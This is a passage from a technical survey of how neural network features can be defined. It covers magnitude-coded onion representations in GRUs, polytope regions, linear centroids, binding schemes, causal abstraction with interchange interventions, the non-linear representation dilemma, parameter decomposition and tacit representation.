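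The curve gives a slightly shorter description of the average vectors than the discrete features do. Listing the averages takes 150 vectors, the discrete description takes ten, and the curve takes six plus a rule for combining them. The curve shortens the description of the computation more. With discrete features, we have to describe how each count feature interacts with each width feature in every head, whereas with curves we need little more than an offset for each head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail in the discrete description a "complexity tax", although they needed the discrete features to find the curve.

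The offset is also good evidence that the counts are composed and not an arbitrary set of points. A single linear map that shifts the whole curve along itself must send each count's vector to the next one. A linear map of a six-dimensional space has 36 free parameters, and this one must map 149 vectors to their successors. If the 150 vectors were unrelated, no such map would exist, and Gurnee and colleagues note that most strongly bent curves don't allow one either.

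However, the ten features are less arbitrary than tiling would suggest. Dictionaries of three different sizes contained character-count features with very similar ranges. By contrast, Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs often split or combine the entries of smaller ones. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line anchors the first feature and so fixes the others. But crosscoders of different sizes have similar training objectives, and might divide the same smooth curve in the same way even if the divisions played no role in the model's computation.

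A better test would move the activation along the curve in small steps and measure the output. If the model computes with ten separate features, its behaviour might change mainly at the transitions between them, as Gupta and colleagues found when they moved between weekdays. If it computes with a position, the effect of each step should depend on how close the line is to its limit, not on where the crosscoder placed its features. Activating one of the ten features far beyond its normal strength is less informative because it also moves the activation off the curve.

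There is also evidence that neither description is complete. Three features cover counts of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active for every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. If the model uses this distinction, the count would be one coordinate on a surface that also represents line width, or the shape of its curve would depend on the width. In either case, the count isn't a separate feature with its own curve.

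## Features coded by magnitude, region or binding

Most of the definitions above allow a feature to occupy several dimensions but still treat an activation vector as a sum of feature contributions. Several also assume that a longer contribution means the same feature is present more strongly. The clearest exception comes from small networks whose only task is to repeat their input.

### Position coded by scale

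In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn at random from a set of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, so after the last token this vector has to contain the whole sequence. While repeating the sequence, the network receives each token it produces as its next input. The networks had state vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences without an error.

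The smallest networks seem to store a token's position as a scale. Suppose there are three tokens, a, b and c, each with its own axis, and the network writes the first token at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence b, a, c then becomes

$$1\cdot(0,1,0)+0.1\cdot(1,0,0)+0.01\cdot(0,0,1)=(0.1,\;1,\;0.01).$$

The network can decode this by peeling off the largest contribution:

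1. The largest coordinate belongs to b, so the first token is b. Subtracting it leaves (0.1, 0, 0.01).
2. The largest coordinate now belongs to a, so the second token is a. Subtracting 0.1 times its vector leaves (0, 0, 0.01).
3. Only c is left.

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. It also works for repeated tokens. For example, the sequence b, b, a becomes (0.01, 1.1, 0), and subtracting b once leaves 0.1 for the second b. The scales can shrink more slowly than tenfold. If each is less than half the previous one, all the later tokens together contribute less than the current one. A hand-built model with a ratio of 0.4 learned the task perfectly in all five training runs, although the ninth token has a scale of only about 0.0007.

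The state is still a sum, so this code keeps additivity. It breaks intensity scaling, because making the contribution of a second-place token ten times as long gives it the scale of a first-place token. It also breaks linear readout. Consider sequences that contain only a and b. Their first two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the points lie on a line:

| Sequence | First coordinate | Is the second token a? |
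|---|---|---|
| b, b, b | 0 | No |
| b, a, b | 0.1 | Yes |
| a, b, b | 1 | No |
| a, a, b | 1.1 | Yes |

The answer alternates along the line, so no linear probe can separate yes from no. The first token is an exception because it is "a" whenever the first coordinate is at least 1.

To find out what the trained networks do, Csordás and colleagues tried three kinds of intervention. In the first, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. The second did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third replaced token $x$ at position $j$ with token $x'$ by adding

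$$s_j\,\big(E[x']-E[x]\big),$$

where $E$ is a learned vector for each token and $s_j$ is a learned scale that can shrink exponentially with position. An intervention succeeded if the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Size of state vector | One subspace per position (%) | One subspace per pair (%) | Onion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
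| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, the onion intervention's accuracy dropped to 21%. But the intervention's success alone is weak evidence, because it also works on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position. The researchers suggest it works there because the learned scales can imitate those subspaces well enough.

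The failure of the linear interventions on the small networks is better evidence. The method can work on small networks, since it reached 95% with pairs on GRUs of size 64 that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. The GRUs' gates, which control how much each new token changes the state, also fit the explanation. In a network of size 64, the gates closed gradually and together, so later tokens had less and less effect. In one of size 1,024, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions.

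Probes on the networks of size 64 gave similar results. A linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a non-linear one 4%, while a probe that decodes and removes one token at a time recovered 97%. In the networks without feedback, the linear probe recovered 89%. The format therefore depends on the decoder available to the network. A definition that restricts decoders to one step of computation would not count the second token as a feature, even though the network later outputs it.

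An onion needs only 30 distinguishable directions for 30 tokens in nine positions, while a separate direction for each token in each position would take 270. But the network can only retrieve the tokens in order or in reverse, so an onion is unsuitable as a general memory. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but didn't test this.

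### Regions of activation space

The magnitude of activations can matter in other networks too. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the activations in one layer of an image classifier. This changed the classifier's answer for a picture of a cougar to cheetah, although the direction of the layer's activation vector stayed the same.

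This can happen because later neurons have thresholds. Suppose a layer stores a positive number $a$, and two neurons in the next layer compute $a$ and $2a-3$, setting negative results to zero. The network outputs "cougar" if the first neuron is more active and "cheetah" if the second is. When $a$ is 1, the neurons' activations are 1 and 0, so the network outputs "cougar". When $a$ is 4, they are 4 and 5, so it outputs "cheetah".

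This kind of neuron, called a ReLU, is on if its input is above zero and off otherwise. The on/off boundaries of all the later neurons divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the later layers compute a single linear function plus a constant. Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code, a list of ones and zeros showing which neurons are on. In the example, the code is (1, 0) below 1.5 and (1, 1) above.

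"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" suggests that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations. Neighbouring polytopes usually implement similar transformations because crossing one boundary switches only one neuron. This definition requires none of the four assumptions in the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). It takes the later layers into account, and the polytopes' codes are stable under a linear change of coordinates.

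The definition doesn't specify how near or how similar the polytopes have to be. Networks are approximately smooth functions, so almost any sufficiently small region would qualify. A lookup table with 1,024 well-separated vectors could have 1,024 features, one around each vector. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish composed codes from arbitrary points. Black and colleagues acknowledge that it also isn't clear how to use polytopes to break a representation into features that people can understand independently. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

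In their experiments, regions had only a slight advantage over directions. They clustered spline codes from the language model GPT-2 and found groups with a recognisable meaning, such as one for "http" and "https". But most of the directions they found with a standard method also had a single meaning. In the image classifier, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference was small but grew toward the output, and it was absent in the untrained network.

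They also expected the answer to change where a scaled activation vector crossed many boundaries. The boundaries were densest when they scaled the vector down, but the answer also changed when they scaled it up, where there were few boundaries. In the cougar example, the boundary is at 1.5, but the answer changes at 3, in the middle of a polytope. The function there includes a constant, so a direction can change meaning with scale even within one polytope.

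### Directions among local functions

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, also start from these regions, but summarise the function in each region by a vector called its centroid. If part of a network turns an activation vector $a$ into outputs $f_1,\dots,f_k$, the $j$-th coordinate of the centroid is

$$\mu_j(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial a_j}.$$

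This measures how fast the total output changes as coordinate $j$ increases. In the cougar example, the centroid equals 1 below the boundary and 3 above it. According to the linear centroids hypothesis, features are linear directions in the space of centroids. Inputs can therefore share a feature because the network transforms them in related ways, even if their activation vectors are far apart.

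An earlier paper by the same researchers calls the idea centroid affinity, and Lee and colleagues list that paper among the counterexamples to the strong LRH. Centroid affinity is a counterexample only if the strong LRH requires directions to be in activation space. Walker and colleagues present centroids as a direct replacement for activations in probes and SAEs, so their proposal keeps the tools and most of the assumptions of the LRH and applies them to different vectors.

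The advantage is that centroids depend on what the network does next. Walker and colleagues count a characteristic of the input as a feature only if the network extracts it and uses it to form its output. Suppose two kinds of input have clearly separated activations, but the next layer's weights are all zero. A linear probe on the activations would still distinguish the two kinds, but every centroid computed through that layer would be zero. In one experiment, the researchers coloured images of clothing so that colour correlated with garment type to varying degrees, and trained networks to identify the garment. They report that centroids made probes less likely to detect spurious features in this task.

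Centroids lose information, though, because they add up the outputs. A layer that passes on $(a_1,a_2)$ unchanged and one that swaps the two numbers both have the centroid (1, 1). Centroids can also depend on the arbitrary scale of a layer's outputs. If we double the first output of the layer that passes on $(a_1,a_2)$ and halve the weights applied to that output, the network computes the same function, but the layer's centroid becomes (2, 1). Computing centroids all the way to the network's final output avoids this problem, but then they no longer describe a single layer.

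### Red cube, blue egg

A network that processes a scene with a red cube and a blue egg also has to represent which colour goes with which shape. A sum of feature vectors can't do this, because the sum is the same for a blue cube and a red egg. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways to solve this problem, called relational composition.

One way, which Andreas also used, is to transform the vectors with a different matrix for each object before adding them:

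$$r=A(\text{red}+\text{cube})+B(\text{blue}+\text{egg}).$$

If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, "red" has almost perpendicular vectors in the two positions. A linear probe can then detect whether the first object is red. This scheme satisfies every part of the LRH if "red first object" and "red second object" count as separate features. An SAE would find two vectors for each property, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. They point out that the best vector for detecting a property could differ from the best one for changing the model's behaviour, since later layers might use the two echoes differently. A single matrix that mapped many SAE entries to other entries would be strong evidence that the entries were echoes.

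Another way is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let red and cube each be (1, 0), and blue and egg each be (0, 1). If rows represent colour and columns represent shape, the two scenes are

$$\text{red cube}+\text{blue egg}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

$$\text{blue cube}+\text{red egg}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

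To find the egg's colour, we multiply the matrix by the egg vector. This gives (0, 1), or blue, for the first scene and (1, 0), or red, for the second.

In this code, the vectors for separate objects still add, but those for colour and shape don't, because the contribution of "red" depends on the shape. A linear probe can detect red, because the top row sums to the number of red objects. Linear probes don't work on every tensor product, though. The half-turn code from the parallelogram test is also a tensor product, with shape represented by a single number (1 for a cube and −1 for an egg), and no linear probe can separate its colours.

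The main practical difficulty is size. The tensor product of two vectors with 4,096 numbers each has almost 17 million, so most proposals compress it and recover the parts only approximately. Researchers looking for directions would also face up to $m^2$ products of $m$ features, many of which may be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden features "dark matter". They also note that an SAE on a language model found separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. We might expect this if the model multiplied a preposition vector by a context vector, although other explanations are possible.

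Some codes bind two lists of zeros and ones, $x$ and $y$, by shuffling $y$ in a fixed way, then writing 1 at each position where the shuffled list differs from $x$ and 0 where they match. Anyone who knows $y$ can recover $x$ exactly. Without $y$, the result may contain no information about any single digit of $x$, in which case even an unrestricted probe for that digit would fail.

Language models may also bind words by reference. Wattenberg and Viégas describe research in which some language models seem to attach an identifying vector to each word, and words belong together if their identifiers nearly match. In "the cube is red and the egg is blue", "cube" and "red" would share one identifier and "egg" and "blue" another. Only the match matters, so the identifiers could be different in the next text. A direction in the identifier space then has no fixed meaning, and no probe on the vector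 for "red" alone could determine what is red. A definition that treats features as properties of one activation vector would miss this information, because it is in the relation between two vectors.

It isn't clear how much real networks use these schemes. Matrix binding is the most plausible for transformers, because their attention layers already transform information from one token before adding it to another. The survey cites largely negative results for tensor products in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and some positive signs in recurrent networks. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments about echo features and dark matter as conjectural.

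### Choosing other features

The standard reply to cases like these is that the representation is linear and the researcher has chosen the wrong features. The best example is the Othello-playing network, in which linear probes were 62–75% accurate for black and white stones but 99% accurate for "mine" and "yours". As explained earlier, we would expect this gap if the network stores ownership and whose turn it is along separate directions.

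This redescription is informative because it could have failed. The rules of the game define "mine" and "yours" independently of the network's activations, and the new description needs no more features than the old one. If it is right, a colour probe trained only on positions where black is about to move should work well there but confuse black with white when it is white's turn. The network may not need colour, since the legal moves depend on which stones belong to the player about to move. The strong LRH covers only the features that a network uses, so colour would not be a counterexample if the network never uses it.

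This last argument doesn't work for the onion, because the GRU has to output the second token and so clearly uses that token's identity. We could replace the identity with features such as "the amount of a", which is 0.1 in b, a, c and 1.1 in a, a, b. Each amount has its own direction, the contributions add, and a linear probe recovers them exactly. But the positions of a are now in the digits of the amount, and extracting them takes the same non-linear steps as before, except that these steps are now part of interpreting the feature rather than decoding it.

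We could instead treat each combination of a token and a position as a feature that is either present or absent. The state is then exactly a sum of fixed vectors, as the LRH requires. However, the vectors for "a in first place" and "a in second place" are parallel, so the two features don't have separate directions, and linear readout still fails.

If we allow any features at all, the reply always succeeds. For a list of $n$ inputs, let feature $i$ be the property of being input $i$, and let its vector be the network's activation vector for that input. Exactly one feature is active at a time, and

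$$a(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i(x)\,w_i$$

holds perfectly for every network, including one with random weights. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, linear readout will almost always hold as well. This is the counterpart of the problem with unrestricted probes, which make every property decodable. Lee and colleagues' requirement that researchers specify the feature in advance prevents this move. For the same layer and data, "black" can fail the test and "mine" can pass it, and the second result doesn't cancel the first.

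Binding is the hardest case to judge, because a tensor product becomes linear if we treat each combination, such as "red cube", as a single feature. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, this takes 10,000 vectors instead of 200, but both descriptions fit the observed activations equally well. We could decide between them by testing whether the tensor product predicts the vectors of withheld combinations. If it did, the linear description would be correct but would omit how the network builds the pairs. If neither it nor any other simple rule did, we would have good reason to treat each pair as its own feature.

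## Features defined by their causal role in the computation

Many of the disagreements so far depend on how a network uses an activation vector. One response is to define features by that use. On this view, a feature is whatever part of the activations acts as a variable in the network's algorithm, whether it is a direction, a curve or a region.

The definition includes variables that aren't properties of the input, such as the counter in a loop. It also gives plausible answers about which groups of days are features. In a network that predicts when offices are open, "weekend" would probably be a feature, while "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" would not. In a network that schedules a class for those three days, the reverse might be true. To apply the definition, though, we need a way to determine which algorithm a network uses.

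### Swapping the value of one variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply it to neural networks. One of their examples is a task with four symbols, where the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Suppose the symbols are 0 or 1. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

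1. Set $P$ to true if the first two symbols are equal.
2. Set $Q$ to true if the last two symbols are equal.
3. Answer yes if $P$ and $Q$ have the same value.

One small network for the same task has a layer of four neurons, which compute $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $x_3-x_4$ and $x_4-x_3$ and set negative results to zero. Later layers add the first two activations, add the last two, and output yes if the two sums differ by less than 0.5.

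The network is always right, but this doesn't show that it uses the algorithm, because counting the ones and answering yes if the count is even gives the same answers. To tell such algorithms apart, we first propose an alignment, which assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. Here, the first two neurons represent $P$ and the last two represent $Q$. We then test the alignment with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces the activations assigned to one variable with those from another input (the source).

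Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source. The correct answer to both is no. In the algorithm, $P$ is true for the base and false for the source. If we replace the base's $P$ with the source's, $P$ and $Q$ are both false, so the algorithm outputs yes. In the network, the base's activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source's are (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying the source's first two activations into the base gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Both totals are now 1, so the network also outputs yes. This is good evidence for the alignment because neither input produces a yes on its own, so the intervention can't have just copied an answer.

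Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{b,s}\big[N\big(b;\,h_P\leftarrow h_P(s)\big)=A\big(b;\,P\leftarrow P(s)\big)\big].$$

$N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs, and $h_P$ is the activations assigned to $P$. The example has 256 combinations of base and source, and the accuracy is 100%. If we assigned only the first neuron to $P$, the accuracy would be 66%. No alignment works for an algorithm that counts the ones in the first pair, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations.

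### What the test rules out

Interchange interventions can reject a variable that a probe would accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by adding $x_1+x_2$ to the outputs of two neurons and halving the total. The neurons compute $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ and set negative results to zero. A probe could read from their outputs which number is larger, but interchange interventions would reject the hypothesis that the network determines this and then outputs the larger number.

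Geiger and colleagues present that algorithm as a correct abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention with base input (3, 1) and source input (1, 5). If we copy the value "the second number is larger" from the source into the base, the algorithm outputs 1. If we copy the corresponding activations, 0 and 4, the network outputs (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, while the variable "which is larger" keeps only its sign.

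*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes between components that are necessary for a behaviour, which disappears without them, and components that are sufficient, which produce the behaviour when only they are active. Removing a component tests necessity, while interchange interventions can test sufficiency. Geiger and colleagues point out that removal can indicate whether a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

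Explaining a network is different from steering it by adding a vector to its activations. If some part of the activations has the same value for every input, changing it could still have a large effect on the output, so it might be useful for steering. But an interchange intervention on it would do nothing, since the source and base values are identical. A vector that controls a behaviour is therefore not necessarily a variable that the network normally uses to produce that behaviour.

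### How rotations bring linearity back

The equality network is unusual in having separate neurons for each variable. Geiger and colleagues also discuss a network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Before the output, a layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20°, so (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34) and (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94). The next step reverses the rotation and checks whether the two numbers add to 2.

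Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the first input variable should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. But copying the first neuron gives (0.94, 0.94), which becomes (0.56, 1.20) when the network reverses the rotation. These add up to 1.77, so the output is 0. If we instead reverse the rotation before copying the first coordinate, then rotate again, the output is 1.

The overall accuracy makes the wrong alignment look better than it is. Copying the first neuron gives the right output for 13 of the 16 combinations of base and source, but the output should be 0 in 12 of those 13. Of the four combinations where the output should be 1, copying works only for the one where the base and source are both (1, 1) and nothing changes.

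The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a one-to-one function $\phi$ that redescribes the activations before the swap. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors for the base and the source, the new vector is

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_P,\ \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The coordinates assigned to $P$ come from the source, and the rest come from the base. In principle, $\phi$ need not be linear. Geiger and colleagues consider the LRH too restrictive for a general theory. They define "modular features" as any set of variables that a one-to-one change of description exposes, as long as we can set each one separately. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice must leave only the last value. This definition drops all four linear assumptions.

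Researchers usually look for alignments with distributed alignment search (DAS), in which $\phi$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The researcher specifies the algorithm and how many coordinates each variable gets. DAS then gradually adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that this works on a network trained on the equality task, even though inspecting the weights does not reveal whether the network implements the algorithm.

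Restricting $\phi$ to rotations, as DAS does, brings back the LRH's additivity assumption, because the activation vector must be a sum of contributions from separate subspaces. A variable can still occupy several dimensions, and its values can form any shape within them, so DAS requires neither one-dimensionality nor intensity scaling. It doesn't require linear readout either, because the value can be a non-linear function of the coordinates.

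It also requires the subspaces to be exactly perpendicular, which fits poorly with superposition. For example, the vectors for "dogs" and "jump" in the opening example, [2.0, −0.3] and [0.6, 1.8], are not perpendicular. Suppose we use the direction perpendicular to "jump" to copy "dogs" from "dogs jump" into a text about jumping alone. The result contains the right amount of "dogs" but 18% too little "jump". A linear map that can also stretch and skew the space would avoid this error.

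An even more linear causal definition uses pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". As Lee and colleagues describe it, all the pairs must share a subspace, a linear probe must be able to measure the concept, and adding a vector must change it. The definition needs concepts with opposite values, so it doesn't extend naturally to features like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Interchange interventions need only two inputs that can give the algorithm's variable different values.

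### Any algorithm can fit

If $\phi$ can be any one-to-one function, the causal definition has a version of the triviality problem for unrestricted decoders. Suppose a network correctly detects when two bits are both one, but one layer represents the four possible pairs of bits as four unrelated points. Let $\phi$ send these points to the corners of a square, with one axis for each bit. Copying a coordinate from one pair's corner to another's always gives one of the four corners, and $\phi^{-1}$ then returns the layer's actual vector for the corresponding pair. The network already answers correctly for that pair, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

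The same construction works for a lookup table of 1,024 unrelated vectors and ten features. With an unrestricted map, the causal definition therefore can't distinguish a composed code from an arbitrary set of points, at least if the network gives the right answers.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. They make five assumptions:

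- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite texts.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

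Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some alignment map gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues summarise this by saying that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, which is slightly too broad because the two must give the same answers.

In the proof, the map uses one coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables and stores the remaining information about the input in the spare coordinates. This is possible because the activations still identify the input. An interchange intervention can then create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the later layers output what the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused vectors because activation vectors far outnumber inputs. In effect, the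 map itself computes the algorithm's answer and then maps to activations that make the network output it.

The assumption about different inputs fails in the small equality network, which is why no map can make that network count ones. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost certainly satisfy this assumption before training, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

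### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks, which are one-to-one by design and become more powerful with more layers. For the equality task, they used symbols made of four numbers and a small network that was more than 99% accurate. They compared three algorithms: the one described above, a version that computes only whether the first pair matches before producing the answer, and one that copies the first symbol for later use.

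With rotations, accuracy for the two equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stored the algorithms' variables there. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, but the most powerful ones also exceeded 80% on networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

The algorithm that copies the first symbol is an exception. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every map, including the non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the symbol was still present in the activations, so they attribute the low accuracy to the limited power of their maps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

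Their other task used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it answers B in the first case and A in the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights and less accurate for the smaller models after training.

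For the largest model, the result depended on the map's complexity and the stage of training:

| Alignment map | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Eventually perfect |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect at most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

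The model itself began to do the task at around step 3,000. High accuracy with the eight-layer map therefore does not show whether the model has learned the algorithm. Accuracy with rotations followed the model's own performance more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a rotation may perform part of the task.

These results lead to the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another way, but if they allow all maps, they can find variables that the network doesn't use.

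### Limiting the map's complexity

The simplest reply is to require linear maps, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the features are linear. With this restriction, as with SAEs, success is only weak evidence for the LRH. The results for rotations seem to them to support the LRH, but they say they can't formally justify this intuition.

A better approach may be to compare accuracy across maps of different complexity, as researchers have done with probes. Sutter and colleagues note that an earlier study applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. Networks with random weights provide another baseline. An eight-layer map does about as well before the network is trained as afterward, so its success is weak evidence about what the network has learned. One- and two-layer maps reach perfect accuracy only as the network trains, and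 this improvement must come from the network.

The complexity of a map should depend on more than whether it is non-linear, though. The onion intervention, which worked on small recurrent networks where swapping linear subspaces failed, needs only a vector for each token and a scale for each position, so it is much easier to describe than a deep reversible network. Penalising maps for their description length would favour the onion intervention, although, as with probes, there would be no obvious cut-off.

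### Demanding generalisation

A map that only memorises the right activation vector for each swap should fail on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the task with names, the map no longer worked well when the training and test sentences used different names. They conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction.

New sentences with familiar names are a weak test of generalisation, much like new sentences about the same seven days, because a map could learn how to make the network output "Juana" and reuse this in any sentence. For the lookup table with 1,024 entries, a good test would train the map on some combinations of features and use it to predict the others, as in the tests of composition. A map that depends on the identity of each vector would fail this test.

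Good performance on held-out inputs rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the network or the map does the computation, because a sufficiently powerful map can learn a general rule. In the equality experiments, maps still exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out inputs when applied to random networks. Such a map may compute equality itself and then choose a suitable activation vector.

### Using only what the network could compute

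A third option is to allow only maps that the network's next layer could compute, for the same reason as with decoders. This would exclude the eight-layer map because the next layer could not compute it, rather than simply because it is non-linear.

However, one layer can be a large share of a small network. The equality network had only three layers, so a one-layer map could do much of the task. Sutter and colleagues also found that one-layer maps on the trained equality network became more accurate with more hidden units and more coordinates for each variable. In addition, a later layer only has to read a variable, while an interchange intervention needs an inverse map to write the new value back, and there may be no simple inverse even if the variable is easy to read.

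None of these restrictions guarantees a unique answer. Sutter and colleagues cite research showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces. They also cite a dispute about subspace interventions that change the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of the one the network normally uses. Critics regard these cases as illusions, while others attribute them to the way researchers evaluated the interventions.

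It can be hard to settle on the variables in a network's algorithm, and researchers have revised their account of a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). In an early analysis, researchers checked every input and concluded that one part of the network multiplies sines and cosines. Researchers later proposed that it does this by approximating two squares and subtracting one from the other, since $xy=(x+y)^2/4-(x-y)^2/4$. Further work found that it approximates an integral instead. The result is a product in all these accounts, but the intermediate variables differ. If a feature is a variable in the network's algorithm, what counts as a feature depends on how finely we describe that algorithm.

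### Decomposing weights instead of activations

The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a deeper problem, that structure in the activations may reflect the data and not the computation. Suppose a layer stores "dogs" and "jump" on separate axes, and the next layer uses the first to detect animals and the second to detect motion. If the two usually appear together, an SAE may give "dogs jump" its own entry, even though the next layer treats them separately.

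Interchange interventions involve the later layers, but they don't fully solve the problem. We could propose an algorithm with one variable that has four values: neither, dogs, jumping and both. If we align this variable with the whole plane, every swap replaces both concepts at once, and the network will give the expected output. The test can therefore accept a merged variable even when the network treats its parts separately, so we also need a reason to prefer the finer description.

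Parameter decomposition looks for that reason in the network's weights. It writes the weights as a sum of components, with three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple. In the example, the next layer's weights might be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

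We can remove the second component without changing the result if a text mentions only dogs, or the first if it mentions only jumping. The natural units are then two mechanisms, and we can define features as the parts of the activations that these mechanisms read and write.

This approach bases the definition on the network's computation, but it still uses the data to determine which components an input needs. If dogs and jumping always occurred together, every relevant text would need both components, and one larger component could replace them. Whether the method kept them separate would then depend on how strongly it favours simple components over using few of them.

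Parameter decomposition can also reintroduce linearity through its measure of simplicity. The simplest weight matrix has rank one, so it reads from a single direction in the activations and writes to a single direction. A method that strongly favors such components will tend to find one-dimensional features. To treat a circle as one unit, it would have to allow components that read at least two dimensions together. Choosing a simplicity measure is similar to choosing a map in causal abstraction, although here the components must also add up to the network's weights.

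### Abilities without a corresponding feature

Smith's objection applies even if we could find every variable. He argues that a network can have an ability or pursue a goal without representing it anywhere as a feature. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system as a whole tends to behave.

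Part of the argument is a regress. Suppose we explain how a chess player chooses a move by saying the player has a mental chessboard. Something still has to choose a move on that board. If this always required another representation, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system must simply act in a certain way. A network might follow the rule for how knights move because of many circuits and rules of thumb, without storing the rule itself.

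Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network represents some facts about the strength of a position. But if AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result, the program may contain no representation of that reason. It will have a variable for the chosen move, but that variable records only the decision. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, although nothing inside them represents reproduction as a goal.

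Identifying a feature can also leave most of the computation unexplained. We can know that a network has a feature for Arabic text without knowing how it recognises Arabic. The feature might depend only on the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar. Smith therefore suggests that circuits may be more basic than features, and that an explicit feature is sometimes a by-product of a computation.

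Causal abstraction can answer part of this objection because an algorithm includes both variables and the rules that connect them. An algorithm for AlphaZero could have variables for positions and their estimated values, along with a rule for searching. The ability to find good moves would come from running the whole algorithm, so we wouldn't need a separate feature for it. Smith's argument is therefore a stronger objection to cataloguing features than to defining them by their causal role.

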